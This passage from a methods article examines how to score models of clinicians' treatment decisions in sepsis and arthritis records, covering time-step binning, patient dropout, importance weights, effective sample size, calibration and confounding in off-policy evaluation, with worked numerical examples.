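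The zero also affects calibration, because the model can't distinguish "no dose on record" from "the clinician gave nothing". If 1,000 decisions have a previous vasopressor dose of zero and 200 of them are first decisions, the model can't distinguish those 200 from the other 800 by that dose.

| | Decisions | Clinician starts a vasopressor | Prediction from previous dose only | Prediction with a marker for first decisions |
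| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First decisions | 200 | 60 (30%) | 10% | 30% |
| Later decisions | 800 | 40 (5%) | 10% | 5% |

Adding a yes-or-no input that marks first decisions corrects the probabilities in both rows. It does not improve AUROC within the first row, because all patients there still get the same prediction. Ranking those patients requires their vital signs or other current observations.

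Assuming that previous treatment in arthritis was conventional drugs only causes a similar problem. Patients about to start their first biologic or targeted drug are represented by the same input as patients who have stopped one and gone back to conventional drugs, but the right predictions for the two groups are probably quite different.

### Patients who leave before the later stages

Scores at different stages also come from different sets of patients, because records in the sepsis task run for up to 18 steps but end earlier if the patient dies or leaves. A quarter of patients have ten steps or fewer, and about a quarter have 17 or more.

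In Sun and Tang's sepsis data, patients who died spent a mean of 61.4 hours in intensive care, compared with 45.7 hours for survivors. Later treatment steps therefore tend to contain a larger share of patients who will die.

This can produce a trend even if the model's accuracy for each kind of patient stays the same at every step. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for stable patients and 50% of the time for unstable ones.

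| | Steady patients | Unstable patients | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 80 | 20 | 82% |
| Step 15 | 20 | 15 | 73% |

Accuracy falls by nine points only because more of the steady patients have gone home. If the unstable patients had left first, accuracy would have risen. This suggests another possible explanation for the sepsis result. The previous treatment may predict better later partly because patients whose doses change quickly have already left.

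One way to test this is to score every step on the same patients, such as those with at least 15 steps, so that the mix of patients stays constant. However, nobody knows at step 1 who will stay that long, so the result has the same limitation as any subgroup based on a patient's later course. An alternative is to keep all patients and reweight them at each step, using facts such as severity on admission.

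The same thing happens more slowly in arthritis. In the registry study, 43% of patients reached a third therapy and 19% (1,133) reached a fifth. The researchers suspect that many of the longest sequences belong to patients whose disease is difficult to treat. If the analyst defines stage by the number of therapies, patients who did well on their first drug contribute many visits but never appear at the later stages.

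### Observations from after the decision

The results for each stage depend on how researchers convert irregular hospital records into equal time steps. Suppose a patient's systolic blood pressure is 80 at 8:15, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and the next three readings are 105, 110 and 115. If all of this falls in one time step from 8:00 to noon, the average pressure for that step is about 103. Pairing this average with the treatment from the same step would make it look as if the doctor started the drug when the patient's blood pressure was normal.

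Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call this look-ahead bias. A model trained on such data learns partly from the effects of the treatment it has to predict. Its score on similar test data may be too high, because the jump in blood pressure reveals that the patient got the drug, whereas at the bedside the model would have only the reading of 80.

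The recommended fix, which Sun and Tang use, is to take observations from the window before the treatment. Matsson and colleagues do not state which window their sepsis observations come from. If they come from the same window as the treatment, current observations would look more useful than they are, especially in the first hours, when doctors often act soon after a bad reading.

Frost and colleagues show that using the previous window creates a different problem. Suppose a patient's glucose is normal all morning but high at 13:00, and a nurse raises the insulin at 13:14. If the windows run from 8:00 to noon and from noon to 16:00, the dataset links the insulin increase to the normal morning glucose. The high reading falls in the afternoon window, so it appears to be a result of the increase instead of the reason for it.

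To find out how often this happens, they searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin for high glucose readings followed by an insulin increase, and low readings followed by a decrease or a stop.

| Glucose reading | Response | Pairs | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10.0 mmol/L | insulin increased | 39,342 | 14 minutes |
| Below 3.9 mmol/L | insulin reduced or stopped | 2,049 | 8 minutes |

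In over 70% of pairs, the reading and the response fell in the same window, which reverses their order in the processed data. This share rose as the windows got wider. Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. A 14-minute delay that begins at a random time falls entirely inside a one-hour window 77% of the time and inside a four-hour window 94% of the time.

Neither way of matching observations to treatments is therefore reliable when clinicians respond within minutes. A model that uses the previous window may score poorly at the steps where clinicians reacted fastest, because its input doesn't include the reading they reacted to. Using the observations available at the moment of each decision avoids both problems but requires giving up equal time steps.

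### What equal time steps do to a policy in use

Frost and colleagues also tested whether equal time steps make policies worse. They used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. Their version has 30 virtual patients, with 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. They changed the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours.

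A policy trained in the simulator to about 70–80% of its best performance stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician and generated ten million time steps of data. Frost and colleagues then trained an imitation model and two reinforcement-learning methods on four versions of these data: the original with its irregular intervals, one with a separate decision every ten minutes, and two averaged over two-hour and four-hour windows. They trained each combination of method and dataset 50 times.

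Both reinforcement-learning methods did best with the original data and beat the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, every method did worse than the clinician and up to 60% worse than models trained on the original data. The imitation models trained on averaged data let glucose reach a dangerous extreme in nearly every episode.

The ten-minute version contains no averages, but it splits one decision that lasted an hour into six. A model trained on it learns to choose doses as if they could be changed again in ten minutes. When the next decision is two hours away, a dose suited to a short period continues for too long.

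Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard check on past data, would have missed much of the damage. It is a form of off-policy evaluation that trains a model to predict a policy's total reward. When Frost and colleagues used it on averaged data, it predicted rewards 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate for reinforcement-learning policies trained on the original data and on the ten-minute version.

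The simulation is a harsh test of four-hour windows. Decisions came every 65 minutes on average, so each window blended nearly four of them. The intervals were also unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The 60% figure should not be applied to sepsis, because nobody has run an equivalent test there. But converting data to equal time steps is common. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from past records and found that 43 had done so.

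Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were equally spaced, and one modelled the intervals. An ordinary model of the patient gives the probability of the next state from the current state and treatment, written T(s′ | s, a). As *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this formula can't distinguish the same treatment over different lengths of time. A semi-Markov model also gives the probability of the time until the next decision:

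T(s′, Δt | s, a)

A semi-Markov model discounts a reward that arrives after time Δt by γ^Δt, where γ is the discount for one unit of time, so a reward six months away counts for less than one a week away. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to adapt existing methods in this way and applies three adapted versions to doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots. A model that only describes practice needs a smaller change, such as including the time since the last visit in the state.

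### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Sun and Tang compared four step lengths on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. For each length, they used a recurrent neural network to summarise the patient's history and a simple model to estimate the clinicians' policy from patients with similar summaries. They then trained new treatment policies and estimated the value of these policies on test data, with 100 points for each survivor and none for each death.

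The table shows the AUROC of the clinician model on validation data. The macro AUROC weights the 25 dose combinations equally, while the micro AUROC pools them. The last two columns describe the treatment policy selected for each step length, tested on data with that step length.

| Step length | Macro AUROC | Micro AUROC | Estimated policy value | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
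| 1 hour | 77.2 | 94.5 | 95.8 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 80.5 | 94.9 | 95.2 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 81.4 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 77.5 | 94.8 | 94.1 | 306 |

The usual four-hour step has the highest AUROC, but it doesn't necessarily describe care best, because the model predicts something different in each row. Suppose a patient gets 600 millilitres of fluid in one hour and none in the next three. With one-hour steps, this is a dose at the highest of the five levels followed by three zeros, but with four-hour steps it is a single dose at the middle level. For vasopressors, Sun and Tang use the highest dose in the window, so a brief peak can represent eight hours of treatment.

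Step length also determines what counts as "the first decision". The first fluids, the patient's response to them and the start of a vasopressor can all fall inside one four-hour step. If they do, a breakdown by stage can't show whether the model predicts the order of these events.

Shorter steps preserve more of that order but make off-policy estimates much less precise. With one-hour steps, the estimate from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays is about as precise as one from 48 equally weighted patients. More steps give the new policy more chances to differ from the clinicians, which makes the weights more uneven.

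Sun and Tang conclude that policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and had the best results overall, but the evidence for better outcomes is weak. The clinicians' own value, 94.09, lies inside the 95% confidence interval of each of the four policies in the table. When Sun and Tang tested all four on one-hour data, the four-hour policy had the highest estimate, 97.6, but its effective sample size was only 26. On four-hour data, the one-, two- and four-hour policies were almost identical. The ranking also changed when a neural network replaced the simple model of clinicians during training.

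The comparison includes only stays of at least eight hours, so that every stay could appear at every step length. It therefore excludes patients who died or left before eight hours, whose only treatment decisions were the first ones.

### Separate models or one model that knows the stage

If clinicians decide differently at different stages, an analyst can fit a separate model to each stage or give one model the stage as an input. Matsson and colleagues suggest that future work explore models that depend explicitly on stage.

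Fitting a separate model for each stage allows every variable's effect to differ between stages, and the model for the first decision does not need a placeholder for previous treatment. However, the later models have less data. All 20,932 sepsis patients have a first step, but only about 5,000 reach step 17, and clinicians use the 25 dose combinations very unevenly. In the arthritis registry, the number of distinct treatment sequences rose from 11 among patients at their first therapy to 601 among the 1,133 who reached a fifth, so a separate model for the fifth therapy would have few similar cases to learn from.

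A single model can learn from all stages, but how well it uses the stage depends on its type. A decision tree can ask whether this is the first decision and then follow different rules. Logistic regression is more rigid. With stage t added to the other inputs x, its score for treatment k is

score_k = b_k + w_k · x + c_k t

The term c_k t makes a treatment more or less likely as care goes on, but the weights w_k stay the same, so blood pressure has the same influence on the score in the first hour as on the third day. To let the influence of the inputs change over time, the analyst has to add products of t and the other inputs, which nearly doubles the number of weights and makes the model harder to interpret.

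The three-tree model in *Pragmatic Policy Development* comes closest to a direct test. It uses one tree for the first treatment and the other two for all later stages. The first-treatment tree helped more in arthritis than in sepsis, but the results do not show whether a simple marker for first decisions would have worked as well.

A separate model is easiest to justify for the first decision, because every patient contributes a case and the previous treatment is missing or assumed. For later decisions, one shared model with stage as an input is usually safer. If the shared model still predicts poorly at a stage that enough patients reach, the analyst can fit a separate model for that stage and compare the two on the same held-out patients.

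## Which breakdown each use of a model needs

A policy model can be good enough for one use and misleading for another, because explanation, standardisation and off-policy evaluation each rely on a different part of it. Someone explaining practice reads the model itself. A hospital standardising practice follows only the treatment the model ranks first. Off-policy evaluation multiplies together the model's probabilities for the recorded treatment at every stage.

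### Explaining practice

A useful explanation has to cover what makes clinicians change a patient's drug. The relevant scores are the two losses from the section on critical states: the loss for whether the patient switches, computed over all visits, and the loss for which new drug is chosen, computed over the observed switches.

The fit also has to be measured on a model that someone can read in full. The decision trees for arthritis that Matsson and colleagues fitted needed about 30 leaves to predict switches well. If readers can take in only ten leaves, the analyst should report the score of a ten-leaf tree and how much worse it is than the larger tree's score.

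Some of a tree's size comes from repeated rules. Suppose high disease activity makes a switch more likely whichever of the eight drug classes a patient is taking. A tree that first divides patients by drug class has to repeat this rule in every branch, which takes 16 leaves, while a separate tree for switching needs only two. In *Pragmatic Policy Development*, Matsson and colleagues found many of the same rules repeated under different previous treatments in a single tree fitted to arthritis records. Modelling switching separately can therefore make the model easier to read even if the pooled score hardly changes.

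### Standardising practice

Better probabilities affect a standardised rule only if they change which treatment the model ranks first. The danger is that a large group of patients determines the recommendation for a small group that needs a different treatment.

Suppose 100 arthritis patients whose TNF inhibitor has failed fall in the same leaf of a small decision tree. Of the 80 who have never had a blood clot, clinicians give 60 a JAK inhibitor and 20 a non-TNF biologic. They give the biologic to all 20 patients who have had a clot.

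| | Received JAK inhibitor | Received non-TNF biologic | Rule from one shared leaf | Rule if the tree splits on clots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No previous clot | 60 | 20 | JAK inhibitor | JAK inhibitor |
| Previous clot | 0 | 20 | JAK inhibitor | non-TNF biologic |

The shared leaf assigns a JAK inhibitor to 20 patients with a clotting history, although no clinician gave one to any of them. Splitting the leaf corrects this and raises accuracy for the patients in it from 60% to 80%. But if the original leaf covers 100 of 10,000 test decisions, pooled accuracy rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

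Two breakdowns would expose the fault. The first, by treatment, measures how often the model ranks a drug first among the patients who received it. For the biologic, this is 0 out of 40 patients with the shared leaf and 20 out of 40 after the split. The second, by facts that rule out the usual choice, such as a previous clot, shows which patients get the wrong recommendation.

The share of rare-treatment cases that the model predicts correctly doesn't have to reach 100%. The 20 patients without a clot who received the biologic were apparently similar to the 60 who received a JAK inhibitor, and standardisation is meant to remove that sort of variation. Someone with clinical knowledge has to review the missed cases and decide whether the treatment was chosen out of habit or because the patient needed it. Logistic regression's confusion of a rare arthritis combination with more common ones also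 matters here, because a standardised rule would turn that error into a recommendation, while a descriptive model would only lose detail.

Matsson and colleagues also propose a looser rule that lists the k most common treatments with their probabilities and leaves the choice to the clinician. With k = 2, the shared leaf would list the JAK inhibitor at 60% and the biologic at 40%. The clinician would still see the biologic, but the list would not include any warning about clots.

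### Where importance weights come from

Off-policy evaluation is the most demanding of the three uses. It gives more weight to the records that the target policy would have produced more often. Under the behaviour policy μ, the probability of one patient's whole record is

p(X_1) × μ(A_1 | S_1) × p(X_2 | H_1, A_1) × μ(A_2 | S_2) × …

The terms with μ describe how clinicians choose, and the others describe how the patient's condition develops. Under a target policy π, the choice terms change but the others stay the same, because a drug has the same effect whichever rule selected it. Dividing the probability under π by the probability under μ cancels the patient terms and leaves the importance weight:

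w = π(A_1 | S_1) / μ(A_1 | S_1) × … × π(A_T | S_T) / μ(A_T | S_T)

A record that would be three times as common under the target policy therefore counts three times. If G_i is the total reward for patient i, the estimated policy value is

V = (w_1 G_1 + … + w_n G_n) / n

The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead of n. It introduces some bias, but researchers usually prefer it because it is an average of recorded rewards and so cannot leave their range. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports unweighted estimates from sepsis data that fell many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

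The method requires that clinicians sometimes give each treatment that the target policy would give in the same state, and that the state include all confounders.

For the arthritis patient with five visits, the rule "methotrexate plus a TNF inhibitor whenever the score is above 10, otherwise no change" selects a different treatment at visit 2 from the one recorded. The rule therefore gives the recorded treatment a probability of zero, which makes the weight of the entire record zero regardless of the other visits.

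### How errors multiply over stages

Nobody knows μ exactly, so the denominator uses the policy model's probabilities. If a target policy recommends one treatment at each step and the recorded treatments all match, the weight is 1 divided by the product of the model's probabilities for those treatments. The table shows how this weight grows when the probability is the same at every step.

| Probability at each step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 18 steps |
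| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 35 | 614 |

A large weight can be correct. If clinicians chose each of ten treatments with a probability of 0.7, only one similar patient in 35 would have this record, and that patient has to represent the other 34. But errors in the estimated probabilities make the weight wrong. If the model estimates 0.05 at one step where the true probability is 0.20, the weight is four times too large, even if the other nine estimates are exact.

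This mistake barely changes a pooled score. Suppose that step has two options, so the model gives the other one a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.80. The expected log loss rises by 0.14 at that step, but by only 0.014 when averaged over all ten steps.

The model has to be accurate at every stage, but the first decision needs particular care because it affects every patient's weight, whereas an error at step 17 affects only patients who stay that long. A sepsis model that uses only the previous dose gives all patients the same probabilities at the first step, so at that step its weights don't account for how ill each patient was.

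### Effective sample size

A few heavily weighted patients can dominate an estimate. The effective sample size measures how much precision this costs. If every patient's outcome has the same variance σ², the variance of a weighted average is

σ² (w_1² + … + w_n²) / (w_1 + … + w_n)²

An ordinary average of m patients has a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective sample size = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²)

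The effective sample size is 100 when 100 patients have equal weights, but about 4 when 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99.

The weights can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose a target policy gives a drug to everyone. In the records, clinicians gave it to 80 of 100 stable patients and 20 of 100 unstable ones. With the drug, 90% of stable and 50% of unstable patients survive, so the policy's true survival rate is 70%. The table compares three behaviour models, using the weighted version of the estimate.

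| Behaviour model | Probability for stable patients | Probability for unstable patients | Estimated survival | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.20 | 70% | 64 |
| Too low for unstable patients | 0.80 | 0.05 | 58% | 31 |
| Ignores stability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 82% | 100 |

The second model gives unstable patients four times the weight they should have. Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this error. Without that step, the estimated survival would be 145%, which is obviously wrong. The third model is as far from the truth as the second, but it has the highest effective sample size because it gives every treated patient the same weight. It is also perfectly calibrated over all 200 patients, half of whom received the drug.

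Breaking down the weights by group would reveal both faults. When the behaviour probabilities are correct and clinicians sometimes give each treatment the target policy might choose, the weights average 1 over all patients and within any group defined by facts from before the first decision. These averages include patients with a weight of zero. In the third model, the average is 1 overall but 1.6 for stable patients and 0.4 for unstable ones. In the second, it is 1 for stable patients and 4 for unstable ones. This check becomes noisy with long records, because a few very large weights can determine the average.

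### Small probabilities and calibration

Small probabilities are the hardest to estimate and have the most influence. Suppose an analyst estimates a treatment's probability from 200 similar decisions. If the true value is 0.50, a typical chance error of one standard deviation moves the weight from 2 to about 1.9 or 2.2. If the true value is 0.05, a one-standard-deviation error moves it from 20 to about 15 or 29.

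Luo and colleagues examined the sepsis decisions where their behaviour model had the highest losses and found that the losses were largest where the probabilities were smallest. They took this as a sign that the model is least accurate where importance weights are most sensitive. Their plot is weak evidence for that because the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the recorded treatment. A probability of 0.05 produces a loss of 3.0 whether or not that probability is accurate. Testing accuracy would require taking all the decisions at which the model gave a treatment a probability of about 5% and checking whether clinicians chose it about 5% of the time.

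They also tried to improve the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on validation data. A T below 1 pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. With two options and T = 0.8, for example, a probability of 0.05 becomes 0.025, which doubles the weight.

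In the sepsis data, scaling moved more probabilities close to 0 and 1 and further increased the largest weights for a policy of random treatment. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration can increase the variance of off-policy evaluation and should be used with caution. But the larger weights may also be more accurate, which would reduce the estimate's bias. Even after scaling, random treatment was still implausibly estimated to be better than the clinicians' treatment. On a scale where death is −100 and survival is 100, the random policy had an estimated value of 86.8 before scaling and 86.0 after it, compared with 61.5 for the clinicians.

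If a model's small probabilities are too low in the first hours and too high later, a single T for all patients and stages cannot correct both errors. Calibration for off-policy evaluation therefore has to be checked at each stage, especially for small probabilities.

### How much history the weights need

For their arthritis task, Matsson and colleagues plotted the median inverse product at each of the first ten stages. They compared logistic regression on three states with a recurrent neural network that receives the full history. The pooled AUROC values in the table come from the same paper.

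| Model and state | Pooled AUROC | Growth of the median inverse product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, previous treatment | 94.7 | much faster |
| Logistic regression, previous treatment and current observations | 95.6 | much faster |
| The same, plus running totals | 96.1 | slower |
| Recurrent neural network, full history | 96.8 | slower |

The four models have nearly the same AUROC, but their inverse products grow far apart as treatment continues. The logarithm of an inverse product is the sum of the log losses at each stage, so a model whose log loss is 0.1 higher per stage has an inverse product 2.7 times as large after ten stages. Half of the patients have between three and eight stages, so the figures for stage ten describe fewer than a quarter of all patients.

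Matsson and colleagues conclude that the faster growth increases the variance of off-policy evaluation. Their plot alone can't establish this, because it shows medians, while the variance depends mainly on the few largest weights. The median and the variance can even move in opposite directions.

Suppose two hospitals each treat 100 identical patients. One gives a drug to 90 of them and the other to 10, and survival does not depend on the hospital. An analyst wants to estimate what survival would be if everyone received the drug.

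| | Model without hospital | Model with hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Median inverse probability of the recorded choice | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mean inverse probability of the recorded choice | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest weight for a treated patient | 2 | 10 |
| Effective sample size | 100 | 36 |

The model that includes the hospital predicts much better and has a lower median inverse probability, but its estimate is less precise. This is because the ten treated patients at the second hospital have to represent all 100 patients there, so each gets a weight of 10. The mean inverse probability is still 2, because it equals the number of options whenever the model's probabilities are correct and clinicians use every option. Since the median is lower and the mean is the same, some values must be larger.

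The arthritis result is still a reason for caution about coarse histories, because a model that leaves out past treatments may leave out confounders. But the analyst needs both the median and the upper end of the weights for a particular target policy to judge the variance.

### Confounders or prediction?

The example of the two hospitals supports an objection from causal inference. In off-policy evaluation, the treatment model is used to remove confounding, so an analyst should include the confounders rather than try to predict treatment as well as possible. The objection rests on a premise from Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 paper, that the state has to include every confounder. A variable that affects the treatment decision but not the outcome is not a confounder.

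When patients are treated over time, the two aims often coincide. The drugs that have already failed an arthritis patient influence both what the rheumatologist tries next and how well it is likely to work. Omitting these drugs from the state makes predictions worse and leaves confounding in place. The aims differ in three situations.

If a hospital differs from others only in its prescribing habits, adding it to the model improves the prediction of treatment but makes the estimated treatment effect less precise, without removing any bias. If the hospital also admits sicker patients or gives better care in other ways, it is a confounder and belongs in the model.

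Another is a confounder that has little effect on treatment but a large effect on outcome. Suppose robust and frail patients are equally common, clinicians give a drug to 55% of robust patients and 45% of frail ones, and 90% of robust and 30% of frail patients survive with it. Frailty predicts treatment with an AUROC of only 0.55, so a search for the best small model could easily drop it. Estimated survival under a policy of treating everyone would then be 63% instead of the true 60%. That error is large enough to create or hide the kind of improvement researchers report for new policies.

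The third is a confounder missing from the records, such as the unlabelled move to comfort care in the sepsis data. Ren and Liao cite studies in which 0% to 84% of intensive-care deaths followed the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. A model may predict the falling vasopressor doses of patients moved to comfort care well from past doses and test results, so a good imitation score does not rule out this confounding.

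A recorded confounder can still bias the results if the summary of the patient's history leaves it out. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' current measurements into 100 clusters, used the cluster as the state and learned a treatment policy. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

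The analyst should therefore choose the state differently in light of the objection, but still needs accurate probabilities. Clinicians should first name the likely confounders. The analyst can then check calibration within levels of each confounder at each stage, for example at the first vasopressor decision, separately for patients with low and normal blood pressure. Variables that predict only treatment can be left out of the state.

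### Policies built from common treatments

Choosing a target policy close to practice also helps control the weights. Under the rule that offers the k most common treatments, the target policy rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If Z is their total probability under the behaviour model, the ratio at each step is 1 / Z when the recorded treatment is one of these k and zero otherwise. Ten matching steps give a weight of 35 when Z = 0.7 and 1.7 when Z = 0.95.

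In *Pragmatic Policy Development*, Matsson and colleagues estimated the value of such policies with the weighted method. The arthritis reward is 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit, averaged over stages. The sepsis reward is 100 for survival and −100 for death. The sepsis records cover at most 24 hours. Each value below is an average over 50 random splits of the data, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

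| Target policy | Arthritis value | Effective sample size | Sepsis value | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians' own | −1.1 (−1.2 to −1.0) | 779 | 71.6 (70.7 to 72.2) | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (0.4 to 0.8) | 406 | 74.1 (66.8 to 82.9) | 64 |
| Two most common | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) | 566 | 74.6 (72.0 to 79.4) | 278 |
| Three most common | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 639 | 75.1 (73.7 to 76.6) | 629 |
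| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 3.2 (0.8 to 4.1) | 17 | 85.3 (68.5 to 95.5) | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.0 (−4.3 to 3.0) | 5.3 | 89.3 (70.9 to 98.9) | 1.7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (−4.8 to 5.1) | 1.3 | 97.9 (59.7 to 99.6) | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value in sepsis, equivalent to about 99% survival, so ranking the policies by value alone would select it. The estimate has an effective sample size of only 1.6, which makes it close to the outcome of a single patient, and that outcome was likely to be survival because about 86% of the patients survived.

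The policies built from common treatments have far more support. In arthritis, always giving the most common treatment would reduce the disease activity score by an estimated 1.8 points per visit, and the range for this estimate is well outside the clinicians' range. In sepsis, the range for the same rule includes the clinicians' value. Matsson and colleagues conclude that such policies can outperform current practice, but the evidence for this is clearer in arthritis than in sepsis.

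The ranges are narrower than 95% intervals would be, and they describe variation between overlapping splits of the same patients. Confounding could also bias the arthritis estimates. For most patients, the most common treatment is the one they are already taking, so the highest weights go to people who stayed on their drug when similar patients changed. If patients left a drug for reasons missing from the records, such as side effects, those who stayed were doing better from the start. The rule would then look effective even if it made no difference. Matsson and colleagues warn that unmeasured confounders may remain and could inflate the estimate for the policy that picks the best recorded outcome.

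Long records are hard to evaluate even for the policy closest to practice. Gottesman and colleagues tested a policy of choosing the most common treatment on 3,855 sepsis patients with records of up to 20 steps. Only 167 patients on average had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged six four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. If clinicians choose the most common treatment 70% of the time, a four-step record has a 24% chance of matching the policy throughout, but a 13-step record has only a 1% chance. The estimate therefore describes short stays, and a breakdown by stage would show how little of the data behind it comes from later care.

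### A sepsis policy that rests on two patients

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) report their weight diagnostics in unusual detail. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among the 25 dose combinations. For each decision, their policy draws eight suggestions from this model, and a separate network picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

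On 500 test patients, the policy had an estimated value of 0.881, compared with 0.667 for clinicians, on a scale from −1 for death to 1 for survival. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. The estimate is doubly robust, which means it starts from a model's predictions of the outcome and corrects their errors with importance weights.

The effective sample size for those weights was 1.9. One patient carried about two thirds of the total weight, and 47% of the ratios at individual steps hit a preset cap. The correction therefore comes mostly from a couple of patients, and the estimate depends heavily on the outcome model. The interval doesn't include uncertainty about that model, because Pei and colleagues kept it fixed when they resampled patients. Some of their other doubly robust estimates are impossible as survival values, such as −1.498 for random treatment.

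Even a network trained only to imitate clinicians, with the same design as the behaviour model, had an effective sample size of 2.46, although fewer than 1% of its ratios hit the cap. Pei and colleagues attribute the low effective sample size to small differences that compound over a patient's stay, but the differences can't all have been small. If each of ten steps randomly doubled or halved the weight, the effective sample size would still be about 23 out of 500. Pei and colleagues also sharpened the imitation network's probabilities with a temperature of 0.7, which probably explains some of the gap.

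For a second group of 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, they mixed each target policy with the estimated behaviour policy to keep the weights under control. They chose the largest share of the target policy that passed three checks at every time step in validation data:

- The effective sample size was at least 10% of the patients, and at least ten patients.
- No patient had more than 10% of the total weight.
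- No ratio hit the cap.

These checks break down the weights directly by stage. The estimated advantage over clinicians fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The mixing may have reduced the advantage by bringing the policy closer to clinical practice, but the patients were also different and the policy chose among only five vasopressor levels.

An effective sample size calculated from the model's own probabilities can't validate the model. As Pei and colleagues point out, evaluating the estimated behaviour policy as its own target gives an effective sample size of 500 out of 500, because every ratio is 1. A very poor model would give the same result. The analyst needs to check both the model's calibration against recorded decisions and the diagnostics for the weights.

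| Use | Strata to score | Score | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | All visits for whether to switch; observed switches for what to switch to | Log loss for each question, from a model small enough to read, compared with the best available model | The model explains why patients stay on a drug but not why they change |
| Standardisation | Patients who received each treatment; patients with a fact that rules out the usual choice | How often the model ranks the recorded treatment first, with clinical review of the misses | The majority's drug becomes the recommendation for patients who should not have it |
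| Off-policy evaluation | Every stage, and levels of each named confounder within it | Calibration, especially of small probabilities; average weight, largest weight and effective sample size | A few patients decide the estimated value, or a missing confounder biases it while the weights look healthy |

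## When a policy helps on average but not in every subgroup

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare on average under a new policy. Before adopting the policy, a hospital also needs to know whether some patients would do worse under it than under current care. Measures of fit can't show this because they compare a model with what clinicians did, and the harm would come from treating patients differently.

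### The effect of a policy on a group

The group effect of a target policy is the difference between two policy values for the same patients:

T(group) = V(target policy, group) − V(behaviour policy, group)

Suppose a hospital is considering a new dosing policy for 1,000 patients with sepsis.

| | Patients | Survival now | Survival under the new policy | Group effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
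| No diabetes | 800 | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
| Diabetes | 200 | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| All patients | 1,000 | 78% | 80% | +2 points |

Under the new policy, 40 more patients without diabetes survive and 20 more patients with diabetes die. Using the policy only for patients without diabetes would raise overall survival to 82%, but someone who saw only the last row would adopt it for everyone.

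In real records nobody knows the values in the fourth column, so an analyst has to estimate them with importance weights. These estimates get noisier as groups get smaller, and estimates for single patients would usually be too noisy to use. The analyst therefore needs groups that are small enough to reveal harm but still have enough patients to measure it.

### Searching for groups that gain or lose

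Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, developed a method for finding such groups. Their estimate of a group effect is

T̂(group) = average over the group of (w_i G_i − G_i)

where G_i is patient i's recorded total reward and w_i is the patient's importance weight. The first term estimates the result under the target policy, and the second is the result under the clinicians.

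Suppose survival counts as 1 and death as −1. A group has three survivors, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and one patient who died, with a weight of 2. Their contributions are −0.5, −0.5, 0 and −1, so the estimated effect is the average, −0.5, and half of it comes from the one death.

Ideally, each patient's true effect would be close to the estimate for their group. True effects are unobservable, but Keramati and colleagues prove that ranking the possible groupings by the following loss gives the same order as ranking them by mean squared error:

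loss = −(average of T̂²) + 2 × (average variance of T̂)

Both averages are over patients. The first term is larger for groupings that separate large gains from large losses. In the diabetes example, putting everyone in one group gives an average squared effect of 2² = 4, while splitting by diabetes gives 0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 10² = 40.

The second term penalises noise. It counts the variance twice because noise moves the estimate away from the true effect and also tends to make the squared estimate too large. Splitting by diabetes therefore lowers the loss only if it adds less than 18 to the average variance.

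The search builds a tree:

1. Start with all patients in one group.
2. Try yes-or-no questions about the patients' initial state, and split on the one that lowers the loss most.
3. Repeat within each new group until no split lowers the loss.
4. Estimate the effect in each final group using patients who were not part of the search.

The variance in the loss is itself hard to estimate. If it comes out too low by chance, the tree makes a split that it shouldn't. Keramati and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Each patient contributes (w_i − 1) G_i to the estimate. If no reward is larger in size than G_max and the weights average 1, then

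variance of T̂ ≤ G_max² × (1 / ESS − 1 / n)

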